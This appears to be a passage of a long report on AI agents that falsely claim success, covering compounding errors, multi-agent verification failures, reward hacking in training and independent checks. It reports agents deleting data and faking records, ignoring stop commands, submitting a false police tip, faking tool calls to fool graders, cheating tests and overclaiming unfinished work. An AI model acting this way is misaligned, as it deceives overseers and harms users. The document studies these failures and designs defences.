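| 30 days | 1,800 | 27,000 days |
| 60 days | 3,600 | 108,000 days |

Doubling the delay doubles the number of unpaid customers but quadruples the time they have spent waiting.

The firm also has to work out who these customers are. In 30 days the agent writes 27,300 "done" reports, and the 1,800 false ones look the same as the rest. If the billing system has complete records, a program can compare the reports with those records in minutes. Otherwise, the firm may have to wait for complaints. In the earlier version of this example, 25 of each day's 60 unpaid customers never noticed, so 750 of the 1,800 would never complain.

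Meanwhile, other work builds on the false reports. If the average refund is $90, the firm's accounts may show $162,000 in refunds that never left the bank. A second agent that answers complaints may read the status "done" and tell customers that their money is on its way. Some customers will get their money back by disputing the original purchase with their card company. If the firm then pays all 1,800 refunds, it pays those customers twice. By then the firm may also have changed the agent's model or instructions, or deleted the old logs, which makes the original fault harder to reproduce.

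Noticing an error early helps only if someone can still stop it. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) describes a researcher at Meta who let an agent called OpenClaw sort her email. When it began deleting messages in bulk, she sent stop commands from her phone, but the agent carried on until she ended the process by hand.

### A vending machine with late deliveries

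An agent can also go wrong during a delay when nothing has failed. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had agents run a simulated vending-machine business. The agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It finds suppliers, orders goods by email and sets prices. The goods arrive a few days later, and the agent gets an email when they are in storage. A subagent, which stands in for a human worker, then moves them into the machine. A run lasts 2,000 messages, or ends early if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row.

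Many failed runs began with the supplier's order confirmation, which gave an expected delivery date. On the morning of that date, the agent assumed the goods had arrived and told the subagent to restock. If the delivery was coming later in the day, the subagent found nothing in storage and returned an error. The agent could have solved the problem by waiting for the delivery email or checking again that evening, but it looked for another explanation instead.

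In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated the error as a system failure and announced that it was closing the business. When the simulation kept charging the $2 daily fee, the model reported the charges to the FBI as a financial crime. OpenAI's o3-mini made the same mistake about a delivery and later began writing its tool calls as ordinary text, so it did nothing for about 1,300 messages.

Claude 3.5 Haiku made the opposite mistake. It checked the storage only once, before the goods arrived, and concluded that the supplier had taken its money and sent nothing. It emailed the supplier every day threatening legal action, and shortened the deadline from 30 days to one second, even though the goods had arrived in the meantime.

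Few of these runs recovered. Gemini 2.0 Flash declared its business a failure and did almost nothing useful for more than 800 messages. Then it noticed that the delivery email had arrived after its attempt to restock, tried again and made some sales.

On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with cash and goods worth $2,218, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But in its worst run it sold nothing and ended with $476, and every model had runs that went badly wrong. Each model had only five runs, so the averages are rough.

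Backlund and Petersson also examined whether the agents failed because their memory had filled up. The correlation between the day a model's memory filled and the day its sales stopped was only 0.17. That figure comes from the averages of nine models, so it can't rule out a moderate effect. Still, Sonnet's sales stopped on average 51 days after its memory was full, so a full memory is unlikely to have triggered its failures.

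All of these models are now obsolete, and the benchmark has changed. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a second version that covers a full simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, customers who demand refunds, and late or missing deliveries. The score is the agent's bank balance at the end of the year. Andon Labs, which made the benchmark, estimates that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, and Epoch AI says even the best models reach only a small fraction of this.

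In a competitive version from August 2026, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 each ran a vending machine on the same simulated street. Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). This is about 18% of the human estimate, but the comparison is loose because the agents competed for customers.

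A bank balance also can't show whether newer agents still mistake an expected delivery for one that has arrived. *AutoVend* (2026), which introduces another vending benchmark, says more generally that final outcomes reveal little about why an agent succeeded or failed. The newer results show that models still earn far less than Andon Labs thinks possible, but not how much of the gap comes from errors the models noticed too late.

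### How errors multiply over a long task

Even a small error rate matters if an agent takes hundreds of steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, begin with a simple model. Let *p* be the chance that any one step is right, and assume that *p* stays constant and the agent never corrects a mistake. The number of steps at which its chance of a flawless run falls to *s* is:

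*H*<sub>s</sub> = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

An agent with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without a mistake, and raising its accuracy to 99.9% increases that to about 693 steps. Sinha and colleagues use this to argue that small gains in accuracy can greatly increase the length of the tasks an agent can complete.

When an agent is allowed to redo its work, finding errors late means it has more to repeat. Under the same assumptions, suppose a perfect check runs at fixed intervals, and whenever it finds an error, the agent repeats everything since the last successful check. The table gives the average number of steps the agent needs at 99% accuracy (own calculation).

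| When the check runs | Task of 100 steps | Task of 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| After every step | 101 | 1,010 |
| After every 10 steps | 111 | 1,106 |
| Only at the end | 273 | About 23 million |

Real agents can often repair one part of their work without starting again, so the last row is an extreme case. But the table assumes every step is reversible, which isn't true of making a payment or deleting a file.

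Sinha and colleagues then tested whether *p* stays constant. They gave models a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task requires no planning, and all but the two smallest models they tested got the first step right almost every time. Yet even the best of this group, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

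In a running sum, an early mistake makes every later total wrong, so Sinha and colleagues scored each turn by the change in the total. If the total should be 50 but the model has written 60, and the next number is 40, then 100 counts as correct. Although this scoring excludes errors carried over from earlier turns, accuracy per turn still fell as the task went on.

Two causes were likely. The growing history might be harder to process, or the model's own mistakes in it might lead the model to make more. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, controlled how many were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. An error-free history was just as long but contained no mistakes for the model to imitate.

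Both causes mattered. Even with a correct history, smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start. Very large models, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect with a correct history, but their accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers in it rose. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest it happens because language models learn to continue a text in the way it has begun, and a text full of mistakes is likely to contain more.

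The experiment changed only the earlier answers, so the result is good evidence that errors themselves cause further errors. It also gives another reason to catch mistakes early, since an uncorrected mistake stays in the agent's history and can lower its accuracy even on steps that don't depend on it.

But the effect may be much weaker in current agents. Sinha and colleagues repeated the test with versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before answering, and the models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Training that rewards correct answers may have made these models less likely to continue a pattern. Another possible reason is that the software removed their earlier reasoning from the history, so they processed each turn afresh. Qwen3 was the only family of reasoning models in this experiment, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier.

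To reduce the effect, Sinha and colleagues also asked models to recheck the whole total at every turn, with mixed results. This helped the Gemma models at first, but the extra text soon filled their context window, and the Qwen reasoning models made arithmetic mistakes during the check. Showing models only the most recent turns worked better. Dropping earlier turns is easy in this task because the last total contains everything the model needs, but an agent handling a refund may need an instruction from the first message.

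Sinha and colleagues looked for the effect in more realistic tasks by reading another team's notes on failed agent runs. They estimate that errors similar to self-conditioning occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks). These figures are much weaker evidence than the experiment because they include failures in which the agent repeated a mistake or misjudged its progress. An agent can repeat a mistake because it still misunderstands the task, not because the mistake is in its history.

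### Errors passed between agents

In a workflow with several agents, one agent's output becomes another's input, so an error can spread from one agent to the next. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a chain of agents that had to estimate a probability. The later agents didn't check whether the earlier ones had found substantial evidence, and the chain produced a confident estimate anyway.

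Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied how common such failures are. They developed MAST, a taxonomy of 14 ways in which multi-agent systems fail, and applied it to 1,642 runs from seven systems. A language model labelled the failures. Three of the 14 types concern verification:

| Type of failure | What happens | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|
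| Premature termination | The agents stop before the work is complete | 6.2% |
| No or incomplete verification | The agents check the result partly or not at all | 8.2% |
| Incorrect verification | An agent checks a wrong result and approves it | 9.1% |

Together these make up 23.5% of the recorded failures. The others are faults in the system's design (44.2%) and in the agents' communication (32.3%).

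Better checking could prevent more than a quarter of failures, because a good final check can also catch errors that began as misunderstandings or bad instructions. Cemri and colleagues found that even systems with a verifying agent often checked only superficial features of the result. When they added a check against the overall goal, task success improved by 15.6%. The study used models well behind current ones, so the shares may have changed.

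*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the taxonomy to somewhat newer models. Incorrect verification occurred in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones with Gemini 3 Flash, 83% and 43% with Kimi K2, and 94% and 50% with gpt-oss-120b. The paper concludes that verification failures strongly predict task failure. This link is partly true by definition, since an agent that approves a wrong final answer has both failed the task and verified it incorrectly. The successful runs are more informative. Half of gpt-oss-120b's successes contained an incorrect verification, so an agent can approve a faulty result along the way and still finish with the right answer.

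Agents that work for different organisations have further problems, because each may hold data that the others can't see. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) extends the taxonomy to such cases. One category is "filing on unchecked corroboration". For example, a shop's agent might close a refund case because the bank's agent agrees that the payment went through, although neither has looked at the account. Another is "detection without consequence", in which an agent finds a problem but nothing changes as a result.

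Subagents create a similar risk within a single product, because the main agent can relay their claims without checking them. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 can do this. Suppose a main agent assigns one refund to each of ten subagents, and 6.6% of their "done" reports are false, as at the refund firm. If the errors are independent and the main agent checks nothing, the chance that its summary contains at least one false claim is 1 − 0.934<sup>10</sup>, or about 49%. The user sees one report instead of ten and can't tell which claims the main agent has confirmed.

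Subagents can still be worth using. In OverclaimBench, requiring them reduced the total number of misleading reports. But the main agent has to check the subagent's work as well as ask about it. In Vending-Bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet often questioned its subagent after a restock, while other models usually didn't follow up. Such questions can clear up a vague report, but a subagent that mistakenly reported filling the machine will probably repeat the error, which only a check of the machine's stock would reveal.

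Checking each agent separately isn't enough either. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) points out that failures can arise from how components interact, even when each one works as designed. For instance, one agent might record refunds in cents and the next might read the figures as dollars. Both could pass their own tests while the firm pays each customer a hundred times the refund owed.

### Finding where an error began

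Once someone notices a wrong result, the firm has to find its cause. This is hard because, as *MAESTRO* (2026) found, faulty runs of multi-agent systems often finish without any error message. Judge models that reviewed the same runs also gave different causes for the failures.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) tested how well automated methods can identify the agent responsible for a failure. In one system, which assembles a new team of agents for each task, the methods identified the responsible agent 53% of the time when it processed data and 22% of the time when it used the web. The paper suggests that a data-processing error, such as a script that crashes, leaves a clear trace, whereas search results are often ambiguous.

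In two other systems, Magentic-One and SWE-Agent, the decisive errors mostly came in the first few steps, when the agent planned the task or assigned the work. An investigator who reads backwards from the wrong result may therefore have to go through almost the whole run. The later steps can look sensible because agents were carrying out a bad plan correctly.

### A deleted database that was recoverable

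In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a database during a trial by an entrepreneur and investor named Lemkin. According to Huang, who relies on a report in Fortune magazine, Lemkin had been building a program around a database of business contacts and had written his most important restrictions in capital letters. On the ninth day of the trial, the agent deleted 1,206 records of executives. Huang writes that it also created 4,000 fake user records to hide the damage. When Lemkin asked whether he could recover the data, the agent wrongly said he couldn't.

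The agent's answer was a false *failure* signal. Most such signals only waste effort, but a report that repair is impossible gives people a reason to stop investigating, and the delay can make the report true. For example, if a provider keeps backups for seven days, a customer who believes the report on the first day may have nothing left to restore on the eighth.

The fake records could also have delayed discovery of the error. Someone who opened the database would have found thousands of entries, and a check that only counted them would have passed. It is less clear that the agent created them for this purpose, because Huang's account contains no evidence of the agent's reasons.

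Huang argues that the usual safeguards operate at the wrong level. The user approves individual commands, each of which may look reasonable, but nobody checks whether the whole sequence leads to what the user wanted. This criticism fits errors that build up gradually, such as the refund firm's, better than it fits the Replit case. Deleting a database is a single drastic action, and requiring Lemkin's approval for it could have prevented the loss.

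### A false police tip found after 72 days

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic was running an automated test in which the agent made up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and then carried them out. One page described the murder and had a form for tips. The agent wrote that it recalled seeing someone near the scene who matched the description, but the page contained no description of a suspect, as a law professor pointed out in PhillyVoice.

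The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes Anthropic's report on the incident. The agent's instructions prohibited logins, new accounts, purchases, personal data entry and destructive submissions, but they "did not rule out form submissions". The run would have looked like a success if judged only by whether the agent completed its example task.

Anthropic found the tip 72 days later, on 28 September, while reviewing its test records, and told the police on 7 October. These dates are from the police statement in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*, which calls the delay "unacceptable". The company ended the automated test when it discovered the tip and added a check for future tests. The test may therefore have remained in use for all 72 days, with the same gap in its instructions.

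The police couldn't have alerted Anthropic sooner, because they didn't know about the tip either. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, states that the website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to them. The spam filter protected the investigation, but it also kept the tip from the people most likely to complain about it. The tip stayed in the website's records, so the police could confirm what had happened once Anthropic told them.

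Anthropic says this and the other incidents in its report had minimal real-world impact. That seems fair for a single tip that no detective read, but the outcome depended on a filter that Anthropic didn't control. The number of errors also matters. PhillyVoice gives the example of agents that do a million tasks a day and make a certain mistake once in every 10,000, or 100 times a day. If detection took 72 days, they would make 7,200 mistakes before anyone noticed the first.

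A review of old records can miss cases, too. After some of its models broke into real computer systems during security tests, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents in July 2026. A wider search found a fourth, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that the first review had missed a separate batch of transcripts. Anthropic disclosed the case in September, about eight months after it happened.

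## How training rewards the appearance of success

An undetected false report of success does the most lasting harm when a developer trains the next model on it, because the new model may then make the same kind of report in every later task.

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, and a grader gives each run a score, called the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the model to make it more likely to repeat what it did in high-scoring runs. The grader can be a test, a judge model or a reward model, which predicts how people would rate a response. Training on human ratings is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

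The grader often gives a single score at the end of the run. Suppose an agent has to check 100 refunds against the bank's records. It checks 90 carefully, then reports that it checked all 100. If the run scores well, the algorithm reinforces the false claim along with the careful checks. Smyth and colleagues point out that a single score doesn't in itself favour overclaiming, because a grader that notices the false claim can lower the score. A grader can read the whole trajectory and return only one number. The risk of rewarding overclaiming is greatest when the grader bases its single score only on the final report.

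### When a false claim earns more than an admission

A small model, which is only an illustration, shows how strict a grader has to be. An agent has failed to finish its task and can either claim success or admit the failure. A false claim earns 1 if the grader misses it and costs *k* if the grader catches it, which happens with probability *c*. An honest admission earns *h*. Overclaiming pays on average when:

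(1 − *c*) − *ck* > *h*

This is the same as *c* < (1 − *h*) / (1 + *k*). With *h* = 0.2 and *k* = 1, overclaiming earns a higher expected reward than honest reporting whenever the grader catches fewer than 40% of false claims. The table gives this threshold for other values of *h* and *k*.

| Cost of a caught claim | Admission earns 0 | Admission earns 0.2 | Admission earns 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
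| 0 | 100% | 80% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 40% | 25% |
| 3 | 25% | 20% | 12.5% |

The top left value is for an ordinary pass-or-fail grader, which gives 0 to every failure it detects, whether or not the agent admits the failure. Even if this grader catches 95% of false claims of success, the other 5% are rewarded and admissions are not, so training still favours claiming success.

If a developer rewards admissions of failure too highly, the agent might stop trying. Suppose a real success earns 1, an admitted failure earns *h*, and the agent has an even chance of succeeding if it tries. Compared with giving up at once, trying and admitting any failure earns an extra 0.4 on average if *h* is 0.2, but only 0.1 if *h* is 0.8. If trying takes a long run and the developer deducts 0.2 for that, the agent does better by giving up when *h* is 0.8.

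The agent doesn't have to calculate any of this, since training reinforces whatever behavior has scored better. The model predicts more overclaiming where work is hard to check, because *c* is low there. In his Redwood Research essay, Greenblatt describes seeing this pattern when using Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The agents tended to skip difficult parts of a task that a program couldn't easily check, and then reported the task as finished. His account is anecdotal, and work that is hard to check may also be hard to do, so difficulty could explain some of the skipping.

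### Graders that see the report but not the work

Smyth and colleagues cite two studies of human raters that identified this problem before agents came into wide use. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang et al., 2024) shows that RLHF can inflate raters' impression of success when they observe only part of what happened. For example, a rater who reads "all refunds paid" but can't see the bank's records will give the same score to an agent that paid them all and an agent that didn't report a failed payment. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2025) shows that this training can make models more convincing without making them correspondingly more correct.

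Smyth and colleagues infer that a report that discloses a gap may score lower than one presented as complete, in which case training would discourage disclosure. They didn't test this, but they report a similar explanation from OpenAI, which attributes its o3 model's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI can inspect the graders and the training runs, so its explanation is more credible than an outsider's guess, although outsiders can't verify it.

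Showing the grader an agent's trajectory helps only if the agent can't alter it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to game a security test. METR investigated and found that some agents expected the scorer to read their trajectories and tested ways to tamper with them. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls.

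### Does the model follow the grader?

A model that optimizes for its grader's approval is hard to distinguish from one that optimizes for doing the task, because both behave well whenever the grader rewards good work. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by changing what a model believes about its grader.

Researchers trained two copies of the same model on invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One set described a grader that rewards completing the task at all costs and OpenAI leaders who want honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The documents didn't show any model acting on the preferences, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

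Højmark and colleagues compared an early and a late snapshot from one training run of o3. Each snapshot received a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool. It could then keep the promise or break it to complete the task. The table shows how often each snapshot broke its promise.

| Snapshot | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
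|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The 87% is close to the late snapshot's rate before it read any of the documents. Learning that the grader rewards completion therefore changed little, while learning that it rewards honesty nearly ended the broken promises. The late snapshot may already have been acting as if completion was what counted. Højmark and colleagues found a similar gap in a second test, in which the agent faced bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports.

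A later snapshot might simply respond more to any authority it reads about. To check this, Højmark and colleagues repeated the procedure with harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code, and set the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law against one another in pairs. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the grader's influence grew during training relative to each of the other three, while the pairs without the grader changed comparatively little. The increase in the grader's influence was clear in some tests and small or uncertain in others.

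The method also gave sensible results on models with known tendencies. Redwood Research had trained two models on coding tasks in which they learned to cheat by editing the tests. On one set of short Python tasks, the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. The cheating version of Kimi K2.5 shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 for the original. When Højmark and colleagues trained models to please a particular authority, the method usually identified the right one, but it often failed for a model trained to please users.

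This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more sensitive to what its grader seems to reward, but weaker evidence about agents in use. Højmark and colleagues studied a single capabilities-focused run with no safety training, and most of the tasks were short. Breaking a promise is also different from writing a false final report, though an agent may do both to appear successful.

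### Gaming, a misplaced goal or a mistake

Smyth and colleagues offer two explanations for overclaiming that involve training. The first is that the model is gaming its grader, having learned to make false claims because they earned high scores during training. The second is goal misgeneralisation, in which the model learns a goal that matched the intended one only in training. This can happen even if the grader made no mistakes. If the training tasks were easy enough, agents may always have done the work they reported. A model that had learned to report completion would then have earned the same score as one that had learned to complete tasks, and the two would differ only on a tedious job such as a 500-file review.

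An agent may also report success by mistake. It may lose track of which files it has opened, or recognise a familiar argument instead of checking it. Smyth and colleagues suspect the latter of the models that approved a faulty proof. If such mistakes were random, agents would sometimes report less work than they had done. OverclaimBench has no label for underreporting, so its results can't show whether agents overstate their work more often than they understate it.

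Greenblatt uses the term "apparent-success-seeking" for a general tendency to appear to have performed well. He attributes it mainly to poor grading of hard-to-check tasks, and suspects a mixture of learned habits rather than a deliberate plan to deceive. When he asked agents whether they had completed the full instructions, they typically admitted at once that they hadn't. This makes an honest mistake less likely, because they had the information they needed, though the question may also have prompted them to look at their records again. For many of his examples, Greenblatt is unsure how much of the behavior comes from a misplaced aim and how much from a lack of ability.

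Experiments that change one fact and replay the same run give more direct evidence. In one experiment, DeepSeek v4 Pro had to make a dashboard's charts load in under 150 milliseconds without changing their appearance, and submit its work only if it succeeded. The automatic test for both requirements was out of service. In 2 of 77 runs, the agent met the time limit by changing how the charts looked, noted in its reasoning that the automatic checks wouldn't catch this, and submitted the work anyway.

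When researchers replayed one of these runs from just before the decision and added a message that the test was working again, the agent stopped submitting the faulty work. A message that the test was still out of service had little effect, so mentioning the test can't by itself explain the change. In this run, the expectation that the work would go unchecked caused the false success.

A different run gave the opposite result. The time measurements had become unreliable, and the agent estimated that its code would take about 149 milliseconds, although it had never measured a time below the limit. It submitted the work in 73 of 96 replays without the message about the test and in 55 of 57 with the message, where it often reasoned that the test would settle the question. An agent that wanted to avoid detection would have submitted less often with the message. Wishful reasoning or a habit of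 finishing fits this case better, so one model can make similar false claims for different reasons.

Scoring also affected how often DeepSeek v4 Pro cheated. The agent had to write a program that recognises prime numbers, but one of the six tests wrongly required the program to reject 7. The agent could read how the software calculated its score. It was more than ten times as likely to write a special case for the wrong test when one failure meant a score of zero as when it received credit for each test it passed. This fits the small model, in which a higher reward for honest work makes cheating less attractive. But the model also predicts that larger partial credit would reduce cheating further, and it didn't.

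A model's written reasoning often doesn't show whether a misleading report came from a learned habit or a careless mistake. In tests of 20 models, agents sometimes invented measurements or failed to mention a broken test without planning any deception in their reasoning, which could be as brief as "Let me summarize what I've done." A model can also be aware of being graded without mentioning it in its reasoning. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of this awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading.

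These results make it unlikely that plain error explains all false reports. The late o3 snapshot's behaviour also changed with its beliefs about its grader, which is evidence against a fixed habit of putting completion first. Deciding between gaming and a misplaced goal in a particular model would require checking its training records for false claims that earned high scores. OpenAI's account suggests that such claims did earn high scores in o3's training. For the Claude models, Greenblatt's explanation remains an inference from their behaviour.

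### Training on impossible tasks

OpenAI tried to correct o3's false claims by training it on tasks it couldn't complete and rewarding it for admitting this. Any claim to have completed an impossible task is false, so the grader can detect it without inspecting the work, and *c* in the small model can be close to 1. The reward for admission can also be high on these tasks, although a model that can't tell them from difficult but possible ones might learn to give up too soon.

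According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI reports that the training mitigated the problem. They contrast this with their own results for three GPT-5.6 models, which OpenAI released later. These models left at least one file unopened in 219 of their 300 OverclaimBench runs, and 205 of the reports from those runs (93.6%) were misleading. For the other nine models tested, the share was 75% (own calculation).

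If OpenAI still used it for GPT-5.6, the training was not enough to make these reports reliable. It may have reduced the number of false claims, but nobody tested the same models without it.

The two kinds of task also require different admissions. On an impossible task, the agent has to say that it couldn't do something. On OverclaimBench, the agents could have opened the remaining files, so they had to say that they had stopped early. A model could learn to make the first admission without learning to make the second. Similarly, in Guo and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 disclosed one kind of obstruction but usually concealed another.

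The 93.6% figure also includes both false statements and omissions. The GPT-5.6 models explicitly claimed a complete review in 48% of their incomplete runs, compared with 55% for the other nine models. They left the gap unmentioned in 45% of incomplete runs, compared with 21% for the others (own calculations). Training that mainly discouraged false statements could produce this pattern, but so could many other differences between the models. Grok 4.6 showed a similar pattern.

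Højmark and colleagues raise a more general concern about such remedies. If a model follows its grader, training against a bad behaviour may teach it only that graders penalise the behaviour in certain situations. The model would then admit failure on tasks that resemble the training examples and keep overclaiming elsewhere. A developer could measure this by training two copies of a model, with impossible tasks included for only one, and comparing their reports on long but feasible tasks.

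In April 2026, Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that the problems he had seen would be greatly reduced within a year on tasks like his, and a 45% chance that they would almost disappear. He thought similar behaviour was very likely to persist on work that even experts find hard to judge, where a grader is least likely to catch a false claim.

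## Ways to check success independently

An agent and a judge model that both read a payment tool's false "ok" will probably both conclude that the refund succeeded. A check is informative only if its errors don't follow the agent's. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) expresses the chance of accepting a wrong result as a product:

Pr(*W*) × Pr(*V* | *W*)

A check's false-pass rate is the share of this agent's wrong results that the check accepts. A check can have a high false-pass rate even if its overall accuracy is good. At the hypothetical refund firm, 850 of the 910 "done" reports are true, so a check that accepts every report is right 93% of the time but accepts all 60 false ones.

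Extra checks, like extra votes from judge models, add little if they miss the same errors. Suppose two checks each accept 10% of wrong results. If their errors are independent, only 1% of wrong results pass both, but if they miss the same cases, 10% still do.

Different language models make some of the same errors, and repeated runs of one model have more errors in common. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had models judge wrong answers to questions about medical images without telling them which model had written each answer. Models were consistently more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had written it. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), one review by the same model and one by a different model together found 56.7% of planted errors, more than two reviews by the same model did. The reviewers also differed in ability, so independence may not explain the whole gain.

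### What each check observes

Checks that observe the environment state depend least on the agent, and checks that read only its report depend on it most.

| The check observes | Example | Errors it can share with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Environment state | Look up the payment in the bank's record | A misreading of what the customer is owed |
| Trajectory | Compare the report with the tool results | A tool result that wrongly says "ok" |
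| Report | Ask a judge model whether the closing message describes a success | Any plausible false statement |

*When the Consumer Is an Agent* (Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski, 2026) compared several of these options on the same runs. Seven models had 30 seconds to copy a file to a particular site of a live data storage service, or to delete a file from every site. A program outside the agent's session checked the state every three seconds until the deadline, and its result was used as the correct answer.

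| Basis for accepting a run | Failed copies accepted (of 23) | Successful copies not accepted (of 33) | Failed deletions accepted (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's report | 21 | 9 | 12 |
| No errors from the tools or the service | 14 | 1 | 11 |
| A judge model reading the transcript | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| One look at the state when the agent reports | 1 | 0 | 9 |

The judge accepted no failed runs, but it also accepted none of the 40 successful deletions, so it would have been useless for deletions. Checking the state once worked well for copies but badly for deletions. Changes in such a service reach different sites at different times, so a single check can happen when a change has reached only some of them.

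The agents could look at the state too, and in 20 of the 21 false reports about copies, the agent had done so at least once before reporting. Six times it had found nothing at the destination but still reported success, and five times it treated the successful submission of the transfer as proof of arrival. Giving an agent access to the evidence therefore doesn't replace having something else assess it. *RUIBench* (2026), which tests agents that control robots, found that a fresh judge could recognise 70% of Claude Code's false completion claims and 81% of Codex's from camera images the agents had already received.

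### A checked refund workflow

The refund firm could build an independent check into its workflow in six steps:

1. Before the agent starts, the firm's software writes a success condition based on the order and the refund policy. For a $90 refund, exactly one payment of $90 must reach the card that paid for the order by the end of the next day, and the customer's other orders must stay unchanged.
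2. The agent receives the request and the policy, but not the queries that will test the condition.
3. When the agent requests the payment, the software holds it until the database confirms that the order qualifies and the amount is right. Large payments also need a person's approval.
4. A separate program that can read the bank's payment record, but not change it, looks for the payment at intervals until the deadline.
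5. The program sets the status to "paid", "not paid" or "unknown". If it can't read the record, the status is "unknown".
6. Only "paid" closes the request. The software retries an unpaid refund if that is safe, and otherwise sends it to a person. A person also gets every case that is still unknown at the deadline.

Suppose the agent again reports 910 refunds as done and 90 as failed. The program finds payments for 850 of the 910, confirms that 56 payments are missing, and can't determine whether the other four were made.

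| Status | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Paid | 910, of which 60 are false | 850 |
| Not paid | 90 | 146 |
| Unknown | – | 4 |

If staff handle all 60 additional cases at ten minutes each, the check adds ten hours of work a day. Without it, the firm would do some of this work later, when customers complain, and some customers would never get their money.

The agent shouldn't write the success condition, because it may write one that its own work happens to meet. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) examined 45 failed runs. In all 35 that ended with a final report, the agent claimed to have verified every requirement. In one run, the agent compared frame 60 of its own model with frame 40 of the output it was supposed to match, found no difference, and treated that as proof that every pixel was right.

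Hiding the condition from the agent has a drawback, though. When Orzechowski and colleagues told agents the exact target, the condition and the deadline, and instructed them to keep checking, failed copies fell from 23 to 8 out of 56. The agents still reported six of the eight failures as complete, so the check remained necessary. A sensible compromise is to tell the agent everything the customer is owed and hide only how the firm will test it.

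A record can also have the expected content but come from the wrong source or be out of date. *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (Zhang, Huang and Qiu, 2026) presents EvidenceNet, a system that checks the work of agents that configure computer networks. It specifies which router must supply each required observation and which command must produce it, and it rejects any observation older than the latest known change. In 27 tests, the observation looked satisfactory but came from the wrong router, belonged to a different record or predated a fault. EvidenceNet rejected all 27 observations, while a check of the content alone accepted them. The network was working in 18 of these tests, so the content check was right about those by luck. The refund firm would make the equivalent mistake if it accepted a payment record from its test system, or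 one from before the bank reversed the payment.

The requirement that other orders stay unchanged follows *Task-State Governance* (2026), which describes a separate verifier for agents that operate ordinary software. The verifier looks for visible evidence that the agent made the requested change and confirms that protected fields still show the same values. Without this requirement, an agent could pass the check even if it paid the right refund but also cancelled the wrong order.

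The hold in step 3 matters because a later check can't undo a payment. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) tested a similar hold on a task in which a customer gives false information to obtain a cancellation that the policy forbids. The hold checks the database instead of relying on the customer's story. Agents handled the task correctly in all 16 runs with the hold, compared with at most one of 16 without it. But blocking an action doesn't guarantee that the agent will find a permitted one. In another task, the agent was blocked repeatedly and failed all five runs, so the workflow also needs a way to hand the case to a person.

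### Linking each claim to its evidence

A payment record can confirm a refund, but an agent's report usually contains other claims as well. A claim-to-evidence record links each statement in the report to the tool result that supports it. For one refund, it might look like this:

| Statement in the report | Supporting evidence |
|---|---|
| "Your order qualifies for a refund." | Order record and policy, both read before the payment |
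| "I have refunded $90 to your card." | Payment tool returned "ok"; no entry in the bank's record |
| "I have cancelled the return label." | None |

A reviewer can see at once that the agent never touched the label and that the evidence for the payment is weak. In an ordinary log, the reviewer would have to search for both facts.

*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) presents a system that builds such records automatically. The system runs alongside an agent (Codex in the prototype) and copies the session's transcript, so it doesn't rely on the agent to document its own work. A rule-based program turns the transcript into individual records of messages, tool calls and results. A language model then groups these into units, such as a command with its output, and groups the units into phases, such as inspecting data or validating a result.

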